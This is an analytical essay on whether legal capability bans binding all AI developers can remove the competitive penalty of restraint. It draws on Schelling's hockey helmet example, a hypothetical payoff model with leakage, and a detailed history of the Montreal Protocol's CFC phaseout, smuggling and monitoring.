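# Capability bans that bind every developer: can they remove the competitive cost of restraint?

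## Why restraint costs a single developer and what a rule for all changes

A capability ban is a legal rule that forbids anyone to make or supply a technology that can do a certain thing. Governments have used such bans on chemicals for decades. The European Union has prohibited certain artificial intelligence (AI) practices since February 2025, and members of the US Congress have proposed outlawing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

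The usual argument for a ban is the harm that the technology does, but a second argument concerns competition. A developer that leaves a dangerous capability out of its product may lose revenue, customers or its technical lead to rivals that keep it in. This loss is the competitive penalty of restraint. A ban that binds every developer at once should remove the penalty, because no rival may sell the capability either. The ban then works as a common floor, a minimum standard that binds all competitors, so that meeting it puts none of them behind.

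AI companies already cite this penalty when they loosen their own safety promises. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave up a commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its main justification was that catastrophic risk is a collective action problem, since the level of risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one developer paused alone, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025. It allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce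 the change and first check that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise meaningfully. Employees of several AI companies pointed to the same "intense competitive pressure" in a July 2026 petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has every reason to blame its rivals, so none of this measures how large the penalty is, though the reasoning behind the complaint is much older than the AI industry.

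### Hockey helmets

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling worked out that logic with an example from professional ice hockey. He began with a 1969 *Newsweek* article about Teddy Green, a player who had suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick. Other players still did not wear helmets. Bobby Hull put this down to vanity, many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and some feared ridicule. One admitted that going without was foolish and that he did it because the others did. He said, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them". Green's teammate Don Awrey vowed after the injury to wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he did not wear one.

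So a player could sincerely want a helmet rule and still refuse to wear a helmet without one. If he wore one by choice, he would give up an edge that other players kept, whereas a rule would make everyone give it up. Schelling added that a rule can change what a choice means to onlookers. Spectators might think a player who chooses to wear a helmet is a coward, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

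The National Hockey League adopted a helmet rule in August 1979, but the results only partly fit Schelling's puzzle as a Taipei Times column (2005) retold it, with players who "invariably" skate bareheaded and then vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots. About 70% of players already wore helmets in the 1978–79 season, before any rule, according to a joint statement by the league and the players' union quoted in Hockey Blog in Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020). The rule bound only players who signed their first professional contract after June 1, 1979, and veterans could opt out by signing a waiver. Ten years later, no more than ten players still skated without helmets, according to the hockey writer Sal Barry's *Helmet holdouts* (2019), and the last of them retired in 1997.

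The league also ran something close to an experiment when it made helmets optional again for the 1992–93 and 1993–94 seasons, so that television audiences would recognise the players. Barry (2016), in *The NHL's five most memorable gimmicks from the 1990s*, found one player who went without a helmet in regular play, Greg Smyth of Calgary, who did so for ten games by his own count. If playing without a helmet had still given players an edge, more of them should have done it. Perhaps a generation that had grown up with helmets preferred them. Either way, the players of 1993 no longer needed a rule to keep them wearing helmets.

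### Two developers and one capability

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Two AI developers each decide whether to include a risky capability in their product. If both leave it out, each earns 8. If both include it, each earns 6, because both have spent money on the feature and neither has gained customers from the other. If only one leaves it out, that developer earns 3 and its rival earns 11.

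| One developer's earnings | Rival restrains | Rival includes the capability |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains, no ban | 8 | 3 |
| It includes the capability, no ban | 11 | 6 |
| It includes the capability, ban with an expected penalty of 4 | 7 | 2 |
| It restrains, ban with 30% leakage | 5.6 | 2.1 |

In the first two rows, a developer that includes the capability earns 11 instead of 8 if its rival restrains, and 6 instead of 3 if its rival includes it too. Restraint loses 3 in either case, so both developers include the capability and earn 6, although both would have preferred the 8 they could have earned by both restraining. Each developer's decision to include it adds 3 to its own earnings and takes 5 from the other's. This is a prisoner's dilemma as Schelling defined it: each side has a best choice whatever the other does, each wishes the other would choose the opposite, and both are worse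 off when both follow their own interest.

A ban reduces the payoff from including the capability by the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the sanction. Once that penalty exceeds 3, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. With an expected penalty of 4, a developer that breaks the ban against a restrained rival earns 7, but it would earn 8 by complying. Both developers now leave the capability out, and each earns 2 more than before the ban.

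The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the sanction. If regulators catch every breach, a sanction slightly above 3 is enough. If they catch one in ten, it has to be above 30, which may be more than the firm can pay or a court will impose. The helmet rule in hockey was easy to enforce because a referee can see a bare head from across the rink. Schelling warned that not all behavior is this visible, since people can reveal or conceal a loaded gun or a vaccination scar, and nobody can tell who has fouled a public pond. Much of what an AI system can do is also hidden until someone tests for it.

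### Leakage

The example so far assumes that the ban reaches every supplier, but real bans seldom do. Leakage occurs when the banned activity moves to providers, places or products outside the ban, such as a company abroad or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

Suppose a provider outside the ban keeps offering the capability and takes 30% of the earnings of developers who comply. Two compliant developers now earn 5.6 each instead of 8. A developer that secretly includes the capability keeps its customers and still earns 11 before any penalty. The gain from cheating against a compliant rival therefore rises from 3 to 5.4, and complying is the better choice only if the expected penalty exceeds 5.4.

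The old penalty of 4 is not enough to make both developers comply. A developer does better by breaking the ban if its rival complies (7 versus 5.6), but slightly better by complying if its rival breaks the ban (2.1 versus 2). The likely result is that one developer complies and earns 2.1 while the other breaks the ban and earns 7. Weak enforcement combined with leakage therefore leaves the compliant developer worse off than it was before the law, when it earned 6.

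Leakage also weakens political support for the ban. Without leakage, the ban raised each developer's earnings from 6 to 8, so both had a selfish reason to defend it. With 30% leakage, each earns only 5.6 even if both comply fully, less than the 6 they earned without a ban. The break-even point in this example is 25% leakage. Above that, both developers would gain from repeal and would probably lobby for it. The public may still gain from the ban, because the table counts only the developers' earnings, not the harm the capability would have done to others. But support would then have to come from outside the industry, and the outside provider still causes part of that harm.

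Schelling described the same limit in whaling. Whalers who accept a quota can benefit from their own restraint, but he wrote that no number of them will be better off for it if enough others hunt without limit. The outsiders may even gain from the quota, since they can catch the whales that others spare.

### Capability, use and outcome

How much activity escapes a rule, and how easily regulators catch breaches, depends partly on what the rule forbids. A capability prohibition forbids making or supplying a system that can do a certain thing, whether or not anyone has used it that way. An example is a law against selling an image generator that can undress people in photographs. A use prohibition forbids using a system for a certain purpose, whatever else the system can do. For example, it could bar an employer from running emotion-recognition software on its staff but allow a researcher to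 run the same software on volunteers. An outcome prohibition penalizes a result. If an AI trading agent manipulates a share price, its operator is liable regardless of how the agent works or what the operator meant it for.

A capability ban acts most directly on competition between developers, because it removes the feature from every lawful product. An inspector can in principle find a breach before anyone is harmed. But the banned capability is hard to define, because what a general-purpose AI system can do depends on how cleverly a user prompts it and what tools the user connects to it. The same capability also often has harmless uses, which the ban removes too. Lawmakers sometimes use a proxy threshold instead, a measurable stand-in such as the computing power used in training.

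Under a use prohibition, the developer may keep selling, and the competitive penalty shifts to customers, who give up a convenience that a less scrupulous competitor might keep. Regulators then have to monitor thousands of users when they could have monitored a handful of suppliers. An outcome prohibition relies least on a precise definition and leaves the technology alone, but it applies only after the damage, which is little use if the damage is irreversible or exceeds the firm's assets.

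### Punishment or assurance

The hockey players who kept their helmets on in 1993 behaved differently from the two developers in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a developer that is certain its rival will restrain does better by including the capability, earning 11 instead of 8. If a lone developer with the capability earned only 7, perhaps because customers distrusted it or because an accident could ruin the whole industry, restraint would be the best reply to restraint (8 against 7), and inclusion would still be the best reply to inclusion (6 against 3). Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

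In such a game, each developer would show restraint if it were confident enough that the other would too, which with these numbers means a probability above 75%. Inspections, published test results or a credible public promise might provide that confidence without any fine. A small fine also helps. An expected penalty of 1, which made no difference in the first example, lowers the required probability to 50%. Schelling drew a major distinction between improved arrangements that enforce themselves once people expect them and those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's.

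Theorists disagree about which game AI developers are playing, and the answer may depend on the level of danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. The paper concentrates on outcomes in which firms respond only to current capabilities and safety. Among these, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. At middling risk, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. At high risk, only restraint is stable. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new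 capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar map for two states that could each pause or race towards superintelligence. When both fear a rival's victory more than losing control of the technology, they race. As the harm they fear from losing control grows, they can enter what the paper calls a "trust" game, in which both prefer a mutual pause but neither wants to pause alone. In another region of the map, the leader would rather pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. Assuring the laggard that the leader will pause would not change its choice, because it already expects the leader to do so.

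In both models, the racers have a selfish reason for restraint because a disaster would harm them too. That assumption is plausible for superintelligence but fits most capabilities that governments have tried to ban poorly. Software that makes fake sexual images, for example, harms the people in the images, while its seller can prosper. When the harm falls on outsiders, it is safer to assume a prisoner's dilemma, so a ban has to rely mainly on punishment.

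Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but raised their own risk of a setback. In data from 338 people, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. This looks like the conditional behaviour that assurance depends on, but it comes from an exploratory analysis done after the preregistered hypotheses failed. Contrary to one of those hypotheses, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. A setback in a game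 is not a fine, but the result is a reason to doubt that firms will respond to penalties as neatly as the table implies.

### Who pays for the common floor

The main objection in principle is that a uniform rule does not affect all developers equally. The table gave both developers the same earnings, and Schelling's basic model makes the same simplification. When he relaxed it, some members of the group no longer gained from joint restraint. In one of his examples, the fifth of the population that benefits least from others' restraint is worse off if it joins, unless those who gain compensate it.

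A ban can also easily favor one firm over another. Suppose one of the two developers has built its business on the banned capability and would earn 2 instead of 8 once both leave it out. The ban raises its rival's earnings from 6 to 8 and cuts its own from 6 to 2. Newcomers are especially exposed because they can't spread the cost of testing and legal advice over large sales, as an established company can, and may have nothing to offer except the banned feature. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits, but their model has two firms and no entry, so it can't be used to test that claim. The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals raises the same suspicion, because DuPont, a leading maker of them, stood to sell the replacements. Hockey's rule openly favored veterans by letting them choose while binding newcomers.

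This objection shows that a ban on every developer doesn't treat them all alike. It doesn't rule out every ban, because having no ban also favours the firm least troubled by the harm it causes. But an incumbent's support for a ban deserves scrutiny, since a firm may support a rule because it expects the rule to cost its rivals more. Lawmakers can reduce unequal costs with a derogation, which is a written exemption for a named use, often for a limited time, but every derogation allows some of the banned activity to continue lawfully.

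How far a particular ban can remove the penalty for restraint therefore depends on whether regulators can find breaches and punish them heavily enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, how much of the activity moves to suppliers the ban does not reach, and how the law defines what is banned. The definition affects the other two factors, because a vague one leaves courts unsure what counts as a breach, and a narrow one lets a developer alter its product slightly and keep selling it.

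## The phaseout of ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the standard example of a product that rival companies gave up together under a worldwide rule. General Motors' laboratories discovered them in the 1920s. Because they were cheap, nontoxic and nonflammable, manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there, which breaks down the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorine is a catalyst in this reaction, so a single atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules.

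Thirteen years later, in 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, which eventually ended almost all CFC production. CFC manufacturers fought restrictions for most of those years, then backed a global phaseout. Their reversal supports the idea of a shared minimum standard if they changed sides because the rule would bind their rivals too, but much less so if they did it because they expected to profit from the replacements.

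### An aerosol ban in a few countries

DuPont, the American company that sold CFCs as Freon, had the most to lose. In the mid-1970s it held more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history written with the help of DuPont officials. The company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues,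 2018).

American shoppers acted before the government did and soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other brands followed, which put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon passed a ban, and in 1978 three US federal agencies prohibited all non-essential uses of CFCs in food, drug and cosmetic products. Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden also enacted bans, but the rest of Europe did not.

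DuPont therefore lost a large part of its home market, while ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other US manufacturers lost about 20% of the global market. US factories now had too much capacity, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

This looks like a competitive penalty for restraint, but the ban caused only part of the loss, since shoppers and brands had begun to abandon CFCs three years earlier. European producers probably took few of DuPont's customers. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so factories mostly served nearby markets, and the Europeans gained on DuPont mainly by keeping their home sales while DuPont lost its own. The companies that filled the spray cans may have lost nothing. The alternative propellants were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry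 led its own switch, as Andersen and colleagues recount. European aerosol companies denied that alternatives were available even though the sprays they sold in the United States contained no CFCs.

### DuPont changes its position

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the limits to other uses and eventually ban CFCs altogether. DuPont helped organize a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The pressure soon eased because reports from the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the expected loss of ozone to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont also stopped funding its research on replacements. Richard Heckert, who later became its chairman, explained that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

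British scientists reopened the issue in 1985, when they reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to review the evidence. They found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. DuPont concluded that production should stop growing, and in September it announced its support for international limits.

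Steed and the director of the Alliance also believed that strict US regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. This fear is central to DeSombre's account in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000), in which American producers preferred uniform international rules to stricter domestic ones that would not bind their foreign competitors. They had already faced such domestic rules once, on aerosols. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support for the treaty also depended on an assurance from US officials that no provision would give European producers a competitive advantage.

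DuPont preferred a transition away from CFCs over 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted to finish within a decade. On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. DuPont accepted the treaty as better than a faster phaseout under US law, but maintained that the science justified only a limit on the growth of CFCs.

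Six months later a scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. Within a week, in March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. A company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect that week. That may be true, but DuPont had by then been moving towards substitutes for almost two years. Its managers also knew that the panel's findings would speed up regulation, and one vice-president argued that rivals would announce their withdrawal first if DuPont hesitated. A representative of ICI was unimpressed and said it had long been clear that CFCs would eventually disappear.

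### How the treaty works

The Montreal Protocol's annexes list the chemicals it controls and give most of them an ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much ozone a given weight destroys compared with the same weight of CFC-11. To calculate its total for each group of chemicals, a country multiplies the weight of each chemical by this number and adds up the results. The Protocol's definition of a controlled chemical covers one in a drum or a tank but excludes one in a finished product, so the CFCs inside a refrigerator do not count towards the total.

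Each country then calculates its production and consumption. Production is the amount made, minus any amount destroyed by an approved method or entirely used up as a raw material (feedstock) for other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, imports 20 and exports 30 has a production of 100 tonnes and a consumption of 90. Since 1993, countries have not been able to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so if the 30 tonnes had gone to one of those, consumption would be 120.

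The treaty limits both production and consumption of the chemicals. A member could otherwise have closed its factories and imported from countries outside the treaty under a cap on production alone, or kept them producing for export under a cap on consumption alone. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that limiting consumption reduces leakage while some countries remain outside the treaty, and so makes joining more attractive.

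Developed countries first had to hold production and consumption of the main CFCs at about their 1986 levels. From 1994 they could produce and consume no more than 25% of those levels, and from 1996 none. Governments may grant exemptions for uses they jointly agree are essential, and they have rejected a number of applications. Factories in developed countries could also make shrinking amounts of CFCs for the basic needs of developing countries until 2010.

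This timetable is much stricter than the 1987 one. In 1990 governments meeting in London replaced the 50% cut with a full phaseout by 2000, and they later brought the date forward to 1996. They could act quickly because of an unusual voting rule. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the members voting can tighten the limits on a chemical already on the lists, as long as they include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. Six months after notification, the new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

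The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. The treaty also provided for a ban on importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and required members to discourage exports of technology for making the chemicals. A non-member could be exempt from the trade rules if members found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits. Governments considered also banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They dropped the idea after experts judged it impracticable.

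The protocol gave developing countries more time and money to comply. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the first listed chemicals per person a year could delay compliance by ten years. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to alternatives. Donors had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. Much of the fund's money bought equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in developed countries, as DeSombre points out, so the fund also gave those companies a reason to support the treaty.

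### Why staying outside became costly

An OECD report on the treaty noted that a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released. A country could therefore refuse to join, keep its cheap refrigerants and still benefit from everyone else's restraint. International law lets countries decline a treaty or withdraw from one they have joined. Barrett (1999) concluded that penalties for breaking a treaty achieve little unless something also deters countries from staying out.

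The trade ban shrank the market open to countries outside the treaty. If members bought 20% of the world's refrigerators, a factory in a non-member country that used CFCs and sold worldwide would lose 20% of its potential customers; if they bought 90%, it would lose 90%. A country without its own CFC plant would also have fewer places to buy the chemicals. Each new member therefore made staying outside more expensive for the rest, and beyond a certain number of members, countries had almost no choice but to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The treaty had a head start because nearly all the countries with significant production had signed in 1987. Andersen and colleagues add that much of the developing world's use was in factories that exported to developed countries and belonged to multinationals based in member countries.

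A threat to cut off trade is often not credible, because carrying it out hurts both countries. Barrett argues that the protocol's threat was credible because of leakage. Without a trade ban, CFC production would have moved to non-members, whose factories would have taken sales from members' companies while the damage to the ozone layer continued. Fear of leakage therefore gave members a selfish reason to carry out the threat, whereas in the two-developer example leakage weakened support for a ban.

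Barrett wrote in 2008 that members had never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. The threat also seems to have worked on Russia, which was already a member. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline, other members implied that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett counts this as a success. But Russia also received extra time to phase out CFCs, and smugglers got much of their supply there in the meantime.

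Barrett cautions that a trade sanction is fair only against a country that is free riding, and a poor country may not be, since it may have little to gain from protecting the ozone layer. Payments from the Multilateral Fund resolved that objection. The sanctions also appeared to violate the trade rule against discriminating between countries, although nobody had lodged a complaint when he wrote.

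Membership rose from the 24 countries and the European Commission that signed in 1987 to 170 states by September 1999, and in 2009 the Montreal Protocol became the first treaty that every UN member had ratified. It is hard to say how much of this growth the trade ban caused, because the import ban and the fund both date from 1990 and either could have led countries to join. Barrett also calls the starting conditions unusually favorable, because ozone loss harmed every country, replacing CFCs cost little compared with the skin cancer deaths it would prevent, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make their replacements.

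### The rival explanation: DuPont expected to win

That last condition supports a less flattering account of why the companies changed their position. By the mid-1980s the two main CFCs were barely profitable commodities, which DuPont sold to large customers at steep discounts. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Making them required complex engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, so few companies could do it and profit margins would be higher. But customers would not pay such prices while CFCs remained legal. Maxwell and Briscoe, who describe DuPont's alliance with environmentalists as one between "the green and the greedy", conclude that the company supported a ban because it expected its research to give it a significant advantage in the new market.

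In 1986, DuPont's European competitors also suspected that the company had made a technical breakthrough and wanted regulation to create demand for it. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that many observers saw DuPont's move as a bet on its technological strength. The company had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. It committed over $30 million more in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, the largest research effort of any producer. In 1989 it also announced that it would begin commercial production of HFC-134a, a chlorine-free refrigerant, several months before ICI.

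However, there is little sign that DuPont had a finished product waiting. Its researchers had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. DeSombre finds that DuPont and other companies did stop this research in the early 1980s, and that DuPont resumed it only in 1986, when international limits already looked likely. So the research was at least as much a response to the prospect of regulation as a reason for DuPont to favor it. DuPont also initially asked for no more than a cap followed by a slow transition, which fits poorly with being in a hurry to sell a replacement. DuPont officials denied that expiring patents had influenced them.

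The bet was also riskier than it looked in 1986. CFC-113 was the solvent in the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, and electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for a substitute. Congress imposed a windfall profits tax on CFCs in 1990 and limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less harmful relatives of CFCs with which DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40% of future demand. By 2017 only about 15% of the uses that once needed ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to other fluorinated chemicals, according to Andersen and colleagues. If that share roughly matches volume, substitutes sold at five to ten times the old price would have brought in 75% to 150% of the old revenue before development costs, so DuPont could have come out ahead or behind.

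This evidence partly supports the common-floor account. The treaty did give competitors a common floor, but the largest of them accepted it because they expected to do well under it. American producers had experienced a ban that left their European rivals alone, expected another, and wanted any new rule to bind everyone. But they were choosing between a global ban and a stricter domestic one, whereas the two developers in the earlier example compared a ban with no ban. Those developers also gained from giving up the capability together, while DuPont hoped to gain by selling substitutes. European producers faced less pressure at home, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended, so without the prospect of new products they would have had little reason to change their position. Smaller producers, especially in developing countries, could not make the complex substitutes and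 lost business.

### CFC smuggling in the 1990s

Once developed countries began to restrict CFCs, the chemicals became worth smuggling. According to DeSombre, CFCs were second only to narcotics by value among goods smuggled through some US ports in the 1990s. DeSombre also cites industry estimates that up to 20% of the CFCs then in use may have come from the black market. Nobody could measure the illegal trade directly, and companies that sold legal substitutes had an interest in high estimates. But one scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) warned that even a 10% cheating rate could keep the amount of CFCs in the stratosphere from falling.

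Price was one cause. In 1990 the United States introduced a tax of $1.37 per pound on CFC-11 and set rates for other chemicals according to how much they damaged ozone. By 1995 the rate for CFC-11 was $5.35, about seven to nine times what a pound of CFCs had cost before tax in 1987. The tax encouraged companies to switch, and some observers credit it with more of the phaseout than the limits themselves, but it also made avoiding the tax profitable.

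Most of the demand for illegal CFCs came from car air conditioners. About 90% of American cars had one, and converting a unit to a new refrigerant cost between $200 and $800. A garage that refilled the old unit with smuggled CFCs could charge the driver far less and still make up to $2,000 on each canister.

The staggered deadlines left smugglers with legally produced CFCs to buy. After developed countries had to stop producing CFCs for their own use, factories in developing countries could still make them legally, as could factories in developed countries that exported to developing ones. Some Western companies set up joint ventures in developing countries to keep producing CFCs there. Smugglers could buy CFCs cheaply in Mexico, or in Canada, where taxes were low, and drive them across the US border. Others shipped them to an American port with papers that listed another country as the destination,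 then never sent them on.

The precise definition of the banned chemicals did little to help customs officers. A laboratory can identify CFC-12 with certainty, but it is hard to tell newly made CFC-12 from recycled CFC-12, which remained legal. Some countries exported "recycled" CFCs although they had no recycling equipment. Every exception in the rules made breaches harder to recognise, which reduced the expected penalty for smuggling while the tax was raising the profit.

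Governments responded in 1997 with an amendment that requires each country to license its imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, including recycled ones. DeSombre expected this leakage through the black market to shrink in any case, because old cars that needed CFCs were being scrapped and new ones used other refrigerants. Large industrial users also avoided smuggled CFCs, which often contained impurities that could damage expensive equipment.

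### Unreported CFC-11 after 2012

The next large breach involved new production after the ban had become global. Manufacturers had used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and in 2008 old equipment and products, mostly foam, still held about 1.42 million tonnes of it. Governments reported almost no new production after 2006, and the treaty allowed none from 2010, so emissions should have declined a little each year as the remaining CFC-11 slowly leaked out.

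*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that CFC-11 emissions had risen. NOAA's measurements at remote stations around the world found that the gas's concentration fell by 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0 ± 0.2 a year, although scientists had expected the decline to speed up.

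A slower decline might have meant that the atmosphere was destroying less CFC-11, so the team looked for other signs of new emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere and takes time to mix into the southern. The difference in concentration between the two had grown by 50%, which suggested a new source in the north. Measurements at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii helped narrow down the location. Each autumn, the air there carries some pollution from eastern Asia, including industrial gases such as HCFC-22. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with those gases only after 2012, and the team traced the polluted air back to eastern Asia.

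The team used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate that emissions had risen from 54 ± 3 thousand tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67 ± 3 thousand in 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes, or about 25%. More detailed simulations showed that changes in air circulation explained part of the slower decline, so the true increase could have been up to 50% smaller. But no simulation with constant emissions reproduced the growing difference between the hemispheres.

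The team then considered innocent explanations. Demolished buildings release CFC-11 from their foam, but a rise from demolition should have appeared first in the developed countries that used most of the chemical in the 1970s, and US emissions had declined. To explain the rise, old foam and equipment worldwide would have had to leak at twice the earlier rate. Accidental production during the manufacture of other chemicals seemed too small. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

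Later measurements traced at least 40% to 60% of the extra emissions in 2014–2017 to eastern mainland China. The Chinese government carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. Emissions then fell quickly. These estimates, which scientists published in 2021, correct for changes in air circulation:

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year |
|---|---|
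| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 |
| 2014–2018 | 69 ± 10 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 |

Although the ranges overlap, the changes between periods are more certain than the levels. Much of the uncertainty concerns how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere, and an error there would shift all three figures in the same direction. Annual emissions rose by 13 ± 7 thousand tonnes and then fell by 17 ± 7 thousand. The difference between the hemispheres also shrank, and in autumn 2019 CFC-11 at Mauna Loa no longer varied with the other pollutants.

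Enforcement probably caused the fall in emissions, which came before the pandemic slowed the economy. But inspectors in China found far too little illegal production to explain the emissions. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global decline, and nobody has identified where the rest took place. Producers may have stopped because they knew they were being watched, which would count as successful deterrence even if few were punished.

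The producers also made more CFC-11 than the emissions indicate, because most of the new CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam, which releases it over many years. The 2021 estimates put unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year in 2013–2018 and the amount left in foam by 2020 at 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. If production has stopped, the lasting damage to the ozone layer should be small. But the breach had continued for about five years before the 2018 paper made it public, and the producers had probably sold most of what they made.

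### What made the ban checkable

Fewer than half a dozen major companies dominated CFC production, so governments knew whom to regulate. When producers pooled their safety tests of substitutes after 1987, the programs began with 13 members from around the world and never grew much beyond 17. The list of banned chemicals also left little room for argument, because regulators could tell whether a substance was CFC-11 without judging what its maker intended or how someone might use it.

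The atmosphere provided a third check, one that few other bans have. CFC-11 has no natural source and survives for about half a century, long enough to spread around the globe. A secret factory can keep its output out of official records, but much of what it makes eventually reaches the air, where a monitoring station can detect it without anyone's permission.

Air monitoring cannot always trace emissions to their source, though. Emissions of HCFC-141b, another controlled chemical, rose by 3.0 ± 1.2 thousand tonnes a year between 2017 and 2020 although reported production fell. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* could not locate the source because the regions with good enough measurements accounted for only about 30% of global emissions. The chemical may be leaking from old appliances as people throw them away, or someone may be making it illegally. The exemption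 for feedstocks causes a similar problem, since companies may still make CFCs if they turn all of them into other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* estimates that unreported production of this kind has been growing.

Despite these gaps, the treaty has achieved most of what its members set out to do. Andersen and colleagues, some of whom helped run the treaty, report that members had phased out 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals by 2017. In 2018 they expected ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere to return to pre-1980 levels around the middle of this century. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (2025), Andersen, Rockström and colleagues still described the ozone layer as recovering.

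The exact list had another drawback, because it left companies free to sell close relatives of the banned chemicals. The 1987 treaty did not cover HCFCs, and producers rushed to expand their output of HCFC-22 despite warnings as early as 1988 that it might soon become unacceptable. Governments added HCFCs to the treaty in 1992. Many users then moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too. A proposed European ban on an entire class of chemicals would also cover HFC-134a, the HFC refrigerant that DuPont and ICI had raced to produce.

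## The European Union's proposed ban on PFAS chemicals as a class

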